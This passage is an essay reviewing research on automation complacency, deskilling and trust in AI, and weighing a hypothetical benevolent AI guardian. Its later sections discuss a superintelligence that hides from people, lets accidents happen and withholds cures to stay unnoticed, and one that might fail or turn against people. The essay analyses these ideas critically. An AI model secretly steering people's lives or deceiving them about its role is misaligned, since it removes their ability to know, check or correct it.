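These respondents felt less in control and also trusted AI less. They showed no sign of the spiral that compensatory control theory might lead us to expect, in which dependence on AI makes people feel powerless and feeling powerless makes them trust the AI more. A gentler description, in which AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits, raised trust but still made people feel less in control. However, the respondents only read about a policy, which is very different from living under it for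 years, and they did not have to choose whether to take a precaution or learn a skill.

### Who puts their trust in AI?

*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) found that participants turned to AI for guidance more often when they trusted the available humans less, a pattern it calls "deferred trust". *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that AI can make up for the perceived untrustworthiness of people and institutions where trust between people is weak.

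These findings resemble what compensatory control theory predicts, but they concern distrust of other people, not personal helplessness. A confident person with a bad doctor has an ordinary reason to ask a machine instead. The theory's more distinctive prediction is that people will trust AI more when they feel powerless themselves.

Two studies from 2026 suggest the opposite. *Feeling powerful and less emotional* reports experiments in which people led to feel powerful, for instance by playing a role, became less reluctant to accept medical AI. Dolan (2026), in *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence*, describes research linking a sense of personal control to better experiences with AI. People who feel in charge may be more likely than people who feel powerless to see AI as a tool they can direct.

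A much larger survey suggests that helplessness plays a small role at most. Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries about letting AI act as a companion, mental health adviser, doctor or children's teacher. Trust in online information was the best predictor of willingness in all four roles. Anxiety was linked to willingness only for teaching and mental health, and loneliness was weakly linked to willingness for companionship. After adjusting for these factors, willingness still differed between countries by nearly 30 percentage points.

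Anxiety and loneliness are only rough measures of a lack of control, so this does not refute the theory. The answers also date from summer 2023, when AI was far less capable and people had much less experience with it. Someone who would not have let a 2023 chatbot diagnose an illness might allow it today.

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) describes eight experiments, which found that people who had been thinking about God were more willing to follow an AI's recommendations. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business reports that the choices included films, financial products, dental treatment and romantic partners.

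Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments and found no significant effect. FORRT lists correlations of 0.03 or less for the first four, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, suggest that the result depends on how closely participants follow the instructions and what they already think of AI. Both are plausible, but an effect that disappears so easily is unlikely to matter much outside an experiment.

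Religious people may still be more open to AI than others, even if briefly thinking of God has no effect. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 695 Americans in which the more religious were more open to asking chatbots for moral advice. The main explanation in the analysis was that religious people seek more moral advice from all kinds of sources, including ones unrelated to religion or AI. Seeing AI as a moral authority played a smaller part.

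That looks more like a habit of consulting others than a wish for someone to take over. A person who asks a priest, a sister and a chatbot what to do about an ageing parent is still taking responsibility, and may be taking it more seriously than someone who asks nobody. The survey measured how often people sought advice, not whether they thought about the advice before following it.

AI may also take over some of the role that God plays for believers. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* includes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other sciences. Those who read about AI became less religious, at least temporarily, perhaps because people who expect a machine to solve their problems feel less need for God. If so, a guardian that announced itself might partly replace an existing belief in a protector, and believers would then gain less sense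 of protection than people who had no such belief.

### What believers would make of a hidden guardian

Even if a guardian hid, some people would still believe they were protected. Its rescues would look like luck, and many people see God's hand in good luck. Hoogeveen and colleagues mention studies in which participants, especially religious ones, attributed events such as winning the lottery or meeting the love of their life to fate. If Tegmark's protector god averted an accidental nuclear war, some survivors would thank God. This would strengthen their belief in a protector, though not the one that had saved them, and each later escape would strengthen it further.

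Believers are usually less certain of God's protection than they would be of a proven guardian's. Many expect God to look after them but not to prevent any particular accident, and some hold, like Swinburne, that God deliberately leaves people responsible for one another. This resembles a central bank's constructive ambiguity, except that nobody can consult a reliable record of past rescues. A believer who prays before a long drive still has good reason to fasten the seat belt. People would be much surer of a guardian that had openly stopped every serious accident for twenty years, so the weak effects of thinking about God may understate how they would respond to such a guardian.

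## Reliance on machines that are usually right

Someone who uses a machine every day soon learns how often it fails, whereas believers have no reliable record of how often God steps in. If the machine almost never fails, people may stop checking its work and miss its rare mistakes. Researchers call this complacency. People may also stop practising the task, and then do it badly when the machine isn't there.

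Suppose a woman's car can steer and park itself. If she is reading a message when the car drifts towards a barrier, she is complacent, because she can steer but isn't looking. If the parking system breaks and she can no longer park, she has lost a skill, and paying attention won't bring it back.

Most of the research compares people who have a machine's help with people who don't, or people who have better machines with people who have worse ones. Nearly all the users know about the help, so the studies mainly show how people behave when they have it.

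### Watching for rare failures

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of solving them. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to handle whatever the machines can't. An operator may spend months watching dials and then have to take over in an emergency, when the job is hardest. By then he is out of practice, and people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Both problems get worse as the automation improves, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

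A decade later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of this in experiments on automated monitoring. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability was much worse at noticing when the automation failed. Changing reliability seems to have kept people alert, much as constructive ambiguity is meant to keep banks careful.

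The difference disappeared when participants only had to monitor the system, and they caught failures very efficiently however steady the automation was. So the complacent participants had probably moved their attention to their other tasks, which is a reasonable response to a machine that seems to be working well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of later research, reports that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome the problem.

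### Recruiters with good and bad AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to explain why a better machine can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by checking an application carefully, but she dislikes the work as much as a 10% chance of making a mistake. If the AI's advice is 85% likely to be right, she checks and is always correct. If it is 95% likely to be right, she accepts it without checking and is wrong one time in 20.

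The model also implies that people decide more accurately if they underestimate the AI. If the recruiter thought the 95% advice was only 85% reliable, she would check it and make no mistakes. This could justify hiding how good a protector is, but only if her mistakes also hurt other people, such as the applicants, or if she doesn't count all the harm they do. Otherwise, she would give up 10 by checking to avoid an expected loss of 5.

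Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick out people with strong mathematical ability, and the applications came from an international survey that had tested that ability. Each recruiter got no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one. Those with an AI read a description of its accuracy and had a few practice rounds with it. The table gives the results for the last 32 applications, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

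| Help | Time per application | Followed the AI's advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | – | 72% |
| AI right 75% of the time | 30 seconds | 53% | 75% |
| AI right 85% of the time | 19 seconds | 74% | 74% |
| Perfect AI | 19 seconds | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs spent much less time on each application than those with the worse one, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The worse AI may therefore have made people work harder, rather than the better one making them lazy. The number of times recruiters clicked to see more information, another measure of effort, barely differed.

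The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The gap between 75% and 74% could easily be chance. On a scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the group with the worse AI did better, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with an AI that was 85% accurate could have scored 85% by always following it. They scored 11 points lower because they overruled it too often, so their mistake was relying on it too little. The model assumes that recruiters can find the right answer every time by trying harder, which real recruiters can't do.

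Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in tone as well as accuracy, and suggests describing the good AI in the words used for the bad one. This would come close to testing the claim about a guardian, because the recruiters would have equally good help and differ only in what they believed about it.

### Drivers who stop watching the road

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and slows it for traffic ahead, but the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have together studied whether drivers do this.

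IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies that each gave volunteers a car for a month. In the first, 29 people drove a Volvo. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than with it off. Volvo's software changed during the research, so IIHS divided the drivers into three groups. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, and the third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

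Drivers chose when to switch the system on, and may have done so on easier stretches of road, where they would have been less attentive anyway. This choice is less likely to explain why distraction grew with experience. An earlier IIHS study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, also found that drivers were more than twice as likely to seem inattentive after a month with Volvo's system as they were at the start.

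In the second 2024 study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla. If the car did not detect a slight turning force on the steering wheel, it displayed a reminder, then gave louder and more insistent warnings, then slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per mile driven with the system rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the warnings escalated. They also looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the reminders.

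This is a problem of hidden action, because the car could detect a hand on the wheel but not whether the driver was paying attention. A guardian that helped only people who took reasonable care would have the same problem if it judged care by something people could fake.

Giving drivers more to do may help them stay engaged. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40 to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. But these were survey answers, and cautious people may prefer cars that let them steer.

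Inattention need not make a car more dangerous overall if the automation prevents enough accidents. However, IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash and insurance records that partial automation prevents collisions. Drivers' inattention could be cancelling out a real benefit, or the systems may never have offered much of one. The finding seems to conflict with that of Maheshri and Winston, who attributed fewer accidents and deaths to even low levels of automation, although the two studies may have covered different features.

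### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It was on some days and off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how well doctors did without the system in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

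| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It was surprising because the 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They could see whether the AI was on, so they were not mistakenly relying on it when it was off.

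If AI caused the fall, the doctors more likely got used to searching less thoroughly than forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when they had AI, and research in which people examined mammograms less well when they expected AI support.

But AI may not have caused all, or even most, of the fall. Poland suspended a screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also saw the largest falls, as we would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

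The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. In randomised trials, AI has raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average, yet here the rate with AI was lower than the rate before it was introduced. This suggests the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because using it had made the doctors worse when they worked without it.

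Other doctors may respond differently. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring sign for AI-assisted colonoscopy. It would help to have a trial that assigned some doctors to use AI regularly and others not to use it, then tested both groups without it.

### Learning with an AI that gives answers

The endoscopists were already skilled. People who are still learning could lose more, because a machine that does the work for them also takes away their practice.

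In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

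From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways people used the assistant. In three of them, people asked for explanations or worked through the ideas themselves, and average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied on it to write or fix the code, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. Only about four people followed each pattern, and they chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more interested or more able to begin with.

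*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also give up sooner. In three experiments, American adults worked on fractions or reading questions, some with help from GPT-5. In the fractions experiments, the researchers gave the AI the solutions in advance, so participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The table shows how people did on those three.

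| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the harm is probably too high. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could reach that score by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

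The three experiments provide good evidence that people did worse after losing the AI and weaker evidence that they gave up more. The second result resembles the finding that young children persisted less after an adult took over. But participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist. The researchers also tested them immediately, and the effect may have faded within hours.

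In the second experiment, 61% of people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. People who had the AI but said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had it. Leaving the AI unused can hardly have improved their arithmetic, so the groups must have differed in ability or motivation. The gap between answers and hints fits the idea that copying answers is harmful, but some of it is probably due to such differences too.

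*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People used AI more when it cost them less, and those who asked for its help did worse once it was gone.

### Help that improves learning

How help is designed can matter more than whether people have it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A second version based on the same model gave hints instead of solutions. Its users did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

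Some trials have found clear gains. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains lasted for people who had asked it to explain ideas, but not for those who had used it to write text for them. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 participants, people who practised expressing empathy with an AI judging and guiding their attempts improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

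Participants in the Kumar trial did the work themselves, and the AI helped them see how to do it better. This is like the father who lets his daughter try to tie her shoes before he helps. But leaving everything to the learner is not always best. Fan also describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which students were more likely to revise their work after specific advice than after prompts to reflect, and most likely when they got both.

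These results don't suggest that an AI has to hide to avoid making people dependent. An AI that works openly can withhold the answer and explain why, while a hidden one that silently corrected a student's mistakes would do the same harm as the father who secretly gets the school to settle his son's quarrels.

### Delegation and dependence

Relying on a machine can make sense even if it leaves people worse at doing the task without it. Suppose a shop's staff have forgotten how to add up bills because the till does it. The till breaks down one day a year, and the delays and mistakes cost €300. Keeping everyone in practice would take 40 hours a year at €15 an hour, or €600, so the shop is right to let the skill go. Practice would be worth the money if a breakdown cost €3,000 and practice would prevent most of that loss.

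Whether a loss of skill is sensible delegation or harmful dependence therefore depends on how often the machine fails, how much harm follows, and what people do with the time they save. If a doctor lets software write up her notes and spends the extra hour with patients, a test of her note-writing would not measure that benefit.

Researchers can't tell the two apart from records of how people use AI, because the finished work may look equally good. Fan proposes testing people without AI before and after a period of using it, then again after a delay and on unfamiliar problems. If someone's work with AI improves while their unaided ability stays the same or rises, they have benefited from the help without losing skill. If their unaided ability falls, researchers still need to know whether they will ever need that ability and how quickly they could regain it. To measure complacency, researchers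 could also insert known errors into the machine's output and count how many people catch.

Rismanchian and colleagues' study of an online learning platform, which Fan cites, shows why the unaided test matters. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time studying the kinds of problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. Other things changed over the same period, but a school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have thought its students were learning more.

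Knowing that such a test is coming may keep people in practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of heavy reliance on AI were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of major contests that ban AI. The study attributes this difference to the contests selecting people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Another possible explanation is that people take more care to learn when they know they will have to compete without AI.

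## What changes when the guardian is nearly perfect

Even good protections such as seat belts and PrEP leave some danger, but a guardian like Tegmark's protector god could prevent nearly all serious harm. Nobody has studied people under such a protector, so any conclusion about their behaviour is an inference from simple models and from evidence on much weaker protection.

### Why recklessness would do less damage

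If a guardian prevents a share *q* of accidents, each risky act causes on average 1 − *q* times as much harm as before. For total harm to return to its old level, people would have to take 1/(1 − *q*) times as many risky acts.

| Share of accidents prevented | Increase in risky acts that cancels the gain | Harm left if risky acts double | Harm left if they rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 100% of the old level | 500% |
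| 90% | 10 times | 20% | 100% |
| 99% | 100 times | 2% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 0.2% | 1% |

Doubling the number of risky acts offsets 11% of the benefit when the guardian prevents 90% of accidents, but only 0.1% when the guardian prevents 99.9%.

Without protection, the driver in the earlier example has a 1% chance each year of a crash that would cost her €10,000, and each step up in speed adds €50 a year to her expected loss. Under a guardian that prevents 99.9% of crashes, each step adds only 5 cents, so she will probably drive a good deal faster. But to get back to her old expected loss of €100, she would have to drive so badly that she would crash ten times a year without the guardian. Most people would stop having any reason to go faster long before that.

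Crossing a motorway blindfolded can be a thousand times as dangerous as crossing a quiet street, so some thrill-seekers might take enough extra risk to cancel all the safety that a nearly perfect guardian adds. The long fall in road deaths counts against Wilde's theory, which implies that everybody would do this.

Moral hazard would shrink too. A guardian that watched everybody would remove hidden action, and one that prevented accidents would leave little loss. The main remaining cost would be the rescue. If that cost was tiny, relying on rescue would not be reckless, because people would make the same choice if they had to pay for it themselves.

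A guardian that saw trouble coming could also step in early. It could stop a drunk man's car from starting, which would take away some of his freedom but would be kinder than letting him crash and easier to carry out than a threat not to help. If the guardian protected pedestrians as well as drivers, faster driving would not simply move the danger to people outside the car.

### A failure that hits everyone at once

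This arithmetic assumes that the guardian misses accidents one at a time. The guardian could also stop working altogether, perhaps because of a hidden fault, an attack or a change in its goals. Everyone would then lose their protection at once, after years of taking more risks and practising less. People who build houses behind a levee face the same danger.

Suppose accidents would kill a million people a year without a guardian. A guardian prevents 99.9% of these deaths, but each year there is a 0.1% chance that it fails completely for the whole year. Because it protects them, people take five times as much risk. Their skills also fade, so without the guardian each risky act is four times as likely to kill someone.

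| | Behaviour and skills unchanged | More risk and faded skills |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a normal year | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths in a year of total failure | 1 million | 20 million |
| Total failure's contribution to average yearly deaths | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Average yearly deaths, rounded | 2,000 | 25,000 |

In the last column, total failure causes 80% of all deaths, although it happens on average only once in a thousand years. People could go for centuries without seeing the main danger they face. Even so, the guardian saves more than 97% of the lives that accidents would otherwise take. The gain would disappear only if the guardian's yearly chance of failing were about 5%, or if a failure killed about a billion people.

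A guardian's failure might be catastrophic if it destroyed food supplies or if the guardian turned against people, and it might even kill everyone. If the chance of failure is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. But humanity could also go extinct without a guardian, through war or disease for instance, so the fair comparison is between the risks with and without one. A guardian that replaced a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction with a 0.1% risk would be worth having.

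These numbers are invented, and the result depends most on the two that are hardest to estimate, how far skills fade and how often the guardian fails. A second guardian would help a lot if the two failed independently, since both would fail in the same year only once in a million years on average. It would help much less if both ran the same software, because a single fault could disable both.

### The doomed climber

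In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a related argument that doesn't depend on people becoming careless. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher before she falls. Anyone who cares about her should refuse, so that she breaks an ankle now instead of dying later.

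They then apply the same reasoning to powerful AI, using four premises.

1. The AI will fail at some point. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures make us expect the AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

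It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. The argument holds even if we don't know how much damage a failure will do, as long as later failures are worse on average. But it doesn't apply to every safety measure, because some, such as sterilising surgical instruments, don't make the thing they protect us from more dangerous over time.

The second premise has support outside philosophy. In *Why They Disagree*, three speakers in debates about AI risk argue that more capable systems can do more damage when they fail.

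The argument also applies to a guardian if we replace the AI's power with people's dependence on the guardian. A safety measure that postpones the guardian's first serious failure gives people longer to build their lives around it. Hiding the guardian would not necessarily help, because people could depend on it without knowing it was there, just as chalk takes the climber higher whether or not it makes her feel safer.

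Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and hope safety will improve faster than danger grows. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year, while the chance of failure starts at 1% and falls by 60% a year. The expected damage then falls by 20% a year, and the chance that the AI ever fails is under 2%. If the chance falls by only 40% a year, the expected damage rises by 20% a year.

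They give several reasons to doubt that safety can keep up. Safety depends on "bottlenecks" such as programmers, regulators and off switches, which can never be perfectly reliable. If human error kept the yearly chance of failure above 0.01%, failure would be certain in the long run. Near-perfect safety also demands ever finer control, while causing damage takes no precision. And if people used AI to improve safety, the balance between safety and danger would still fluctuate, so safety might usually be stronger, as Superman is usually stronger than Lex Luthor, but one bad day would be enough for a disaster. The later that disaster came, the worse it would be.

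Supporters of mitigation accept that the AI will fail but want to soften the fall, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that damage is often harder to repair than to prevent; hardly anyone could undo a ripple in a pond, for example. Mitigation may also delay failures or make their timing more variable. If damage grows steeply the later a failure comes, the extra harm from late failures will outweigh the harm avoided when failures come early. They concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them, such as handles fixed to the cliff, which might be a good idea even if they let the climber go higher.

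Cappelen and colleagues call the third group holists, who look beyond the first failure. Some holists think people will learn from it, and some think AI's benefits will outweigh even a catastrophe. Others imagine a terrorist who will destroy a town and then a city whatever we do, but would destroy a village first unless we stopped him. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but it is plainly right. Cappelen and colleagues reply that we can't be sure AI will cause a catastrophe whatever we do, and that a safer record might attract money and make the catastrophe come sooner. They tell those who hope to learn from failure that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb.

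That last answer seems too quick. A bad enough fall might persuade people to stop climbing, and Cappelen and colleagues admit they have no decisive argument against this. A commenter on a forum post about *AI Safety* objects that the main safety measure people have argued for is a pause in AI development, which is more like asking the climber to come down than handing her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues also accept that their conclusion might support a ban on some AI research.

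The argument also weakens once a failure could hardly be worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a climber who is already high enough to die in a fall has nothing more to lose by climbing higher. They doubt that the harm from AI has such a limit, because AI could torture people as well as kill them. But if a guardian's failure would already kill nearly everyone, anything that made that failure less likely or delayed it would be a gain. The argument is therefore most useful for decisions made early, while people could still survive without the guardian.

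### Passivity under better protection

Better protection makes recklessness less harmful, but it doesn't reduce passivity and may increase it. If a small town has ten emergencies a year and a guardian handles 99.9% of them, the residents are left with one a century, and most will never see a neighbour cope with one.

Danaher argues that capable machines could have this effect on morality as well as on practical skills. A moral agent can understand moral rules, act on them and take responsibility for the result. A moral patient can be harmed or helped, so others owe it moral duties, but it doesn't take charge of its own life. Healthy adults are both, while a baby is mainly a patient. Danaher sees a danger that people will use their agency less and that it will weaken like a muscle without exercise, but doesn't expect machines to take away anyone's status as an agent.

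The film *Wall-E* shows an exaggerated version of the result. Its humans live on a spaceship where kind, helpful robots carry, feed and entertain them. The humans have become passive because nothing requires them to act.

Danaher would not worry much about people losing one activity, such as driving, since they could exercise their agency elsewhere and might even have more time for it. The argument therefore depends on three trends that together leave people few areas of life in which to exercise it. Machines take over paid work, which is one of the main ways people provide for others and develop virtues. In government, an official who can't understand or challenge an algorithm's advice to refuse someone welfare does little more than approve it. In private life, people use apps that choose their dates and nudge them to exercise, so they do less of the thinking and persevering themselves.

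Danaher thinks a basic income is a poor remedy for lost work because it makes people recipients of a benefit instead of producers of something valuable. Trials of guaranteed income give some reason to doubt this, but they took place in economies that still needed people's work.

In the published reply, Chan argues that this reasoning leaves two gaps. One is that the machines might not be friendly. Robots that could replace every worker could also replace soldiers and police, and if they attacked, people would have to exercise their agency by fighting back. This objection doesn't apply to a guardian, which is benevolent by definition.

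The other, more serious gap is whether most people would give in to the temptation to rely too much on AI. Chan cites Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that could give people any experience they wanted for the rest of their lives. Many readers say they would refuse to plug in because they want to live their own lives and be a certain kind of person. Chan expects many people to refuse to let AI assistants run their lives for the same reasons, but admits that people with good intentions may still give in to temptation.

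People come to depend on an assistant through thousands of small decisions, most of them sensible. Nozick's machine is a poor guide to this temptation because it involves one enormous decision. A woman who would never plug into the machine might still let an assistant answer one dull letter, then all her dull letters, and then a difficult one from her brother. Drivers with partial automation became less attentive within a month, and presumably few of them had decided to. Chan is still right that this isn't evidence that most people would give up running their own lives.

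Danaher acknowledges that this sounds fatalistic, since people can choose which machines to build, but expects the trends to be hard to resist because companies want profits, governments want efficiency, and individuals want convenience. Many specialists take the danger seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, covers the loss of human agency as a risk, and its definition mentions people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". One expert imagined people handing key decisions to AI tools owned by two companies, which would weaken people's critical thinking and give those companies more influence.

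Hiding the guardian would not help, because an official with nothing left to decide gets no practice at deciding, whoever or whatever has taken over the work. In the same way, a child whose father secretly settles his quarrels gets no practice at settling them.

### What hiding would cost

People can notice that life has become safer without knowing about a guardian, as bicycle owners might at a station where thefts are rare. If a town used to have ten serious accidents a year, a year with none would happen by chance only about once in 22,000 years, so anyone who kept count would soon suspect a change. No study has tested whether people take more risks under a hidden protector, but drivers' response to better brakes suggests that they might.

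The guardian would have to hold back to keep the town from noticing. The yearly number of accidents varies by about three in either direction by chance, so the guardian could prevent perhaps three of the ten in one year unnoticed. Over ten years it could prevent only about ten of the hundred, because chance variation tends to even out. A guardian that could have saved nearly everybody would let about 90% of the accidents happen to keep people careful. It could prevent more if people credited better doctors or safer roads, but they would still know they were safer.

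Tegmark compares a protector god that holds back in this way to the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who know where German submarines will attack but stop only some of the attacks, so that Germany won't realise they have broken its code. A guardian, though, would be keeping its secret from the people it let down rather than from an enemy, and they might never trust it again if they found out.

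Secrecy works better for rare disasters. If a nuclear war would otherwise break out about once every fifty years, there is a 37% chance of getting through fifty years without one by luck, so a long peace would be weak evidence of a protector. As with airbags, announcing this kind of protection would probably have little effect on daily life, so the case for secrecy is strongest where governments and laboratories are deliberately weighing a catastrophic risk.

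Another drawback Tegmark mentions is that a hidden AI can't simply hand over its inventions. It has to wait until people can understand and reinvent them with the help of subtle hints, and it may slow human progress to keep its own technology far enough ahead to stay invisible. People might go on dying of a disease for decades after the guardian had found a cure.

A hidden guardian also can't prevent a panic by reassuring people, the way deposit insurance does when they know about it. Finally, secrecy makes a total failure harder to survive, because people who don't know about a guardian can't check it for faults or plan for its loss. If it failed, they would see accidents suddenly multiply without knowing why.

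### Open alternatives

An open guardian could prevent death and lasting injury but leave smaller losses in place, much as an insurer does with a deductible. A reader commenting on *Free to Optimize* suggested preventing only the biggest dangers, such as accidental death, illness and asteroids, and otherwise leaving people to enjoy themselves. Carpenters would keep all their fingers but still cut themselves now and then, and people could still lose money on a bad business.

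Small losses are a weak deterrent. If the guardian prevented the driver's injuries but left her with a €1,000 repair bill after each crash, one step up in speed would add only €5 a year to her expected loss. She values the time saved at €30, so she would drive faster. The bill would have to exceed €6,000 to keep her at her old speed. There is less need to deter her, though, once the worst harm is prevented, and she can learn from even a small loss that her driving has consequences and get practice at putting things right. This works only where the same carelessness causes small losses as well as large ones, so it does not apply to nuclear war, which has no harmless version to learn from.

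A benevolent guardian could probably keep to such a policy. Letting somebody pay for a dented bumper does very little harm, unlike refusing to rescue them, and the guardian would know that the person gains something from it.

A guardian could also help only when people ask, which would let them choose what to learn and what to delegate. But a toddler beside a pond can't ask, so emergencies would need an exception. Adults could also ask for help with everything. The guardian could offer a hint first, like the better of the two AI mathematics tutors, and do the whole job only if the person still wanted it to.

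A guardian could also require practice, for instance by withdrawing from a town for one day each year, with warning and with help still in reach. In the example of total failure, suppose one day of drills a year would keep everyone's skills from fading. A year of failure would then kill 5 million people instead of 20 million, which saves 15,000 lives a year on average. If each person saved would have lived another 40 years, that is 600,000 years of life. But a day of drills for eight billion people takes about 22 million years of their time.

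On these figures, training a small share of the population thoroughly, as volunteer fire brigades do, would be far better than drilling everyone. Drills for everyone would make sense if people enjoyed them, if the guardian were much less reliable, or if a failure might otherwise end civilisation. Skills people need for a good life, such as settling a quarrel, are worth practising whether or not the guardian fails.

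In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky suggests improving the rules of the world instead of rescuing individuals. People will pray to anything that resembles a god, he says, but nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because they know it makes no exceptions. They learn how it works and use it. A superintelligence could give people kinder rules that were just as stable and easy to understand. Their results would then depend on their own actions rather than on how well they guessed what a powerful mind would do for them.

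Readers of the essay were divided. One said they would lose all motivation to work after learning that the rules had been made easier, and another thought it would feel like living in a playpen. A third wondered whether rules that did everything we wanted could be simple enough for people to understand. "Nobody can drown" is easy to state, but whatever enforced it would have to tell a drowning swimmer from a diver, and people might soon be trying to guess how it decides. Another reader preferred fixed rules for unemployment benefit to an official who judges each case, which is perhaps the most practical version of Yudkowsky's idea. A guardian could publish exactly what it would prevent and make no exceptions, so that people could plan around it.

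In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that would vanish once people no longer needed it. People who expected to manage alone one day would have the same reason to learn that children have. But a benevolent guardian would not leave until they were ready, and people who knew that might never hurry to prepare.
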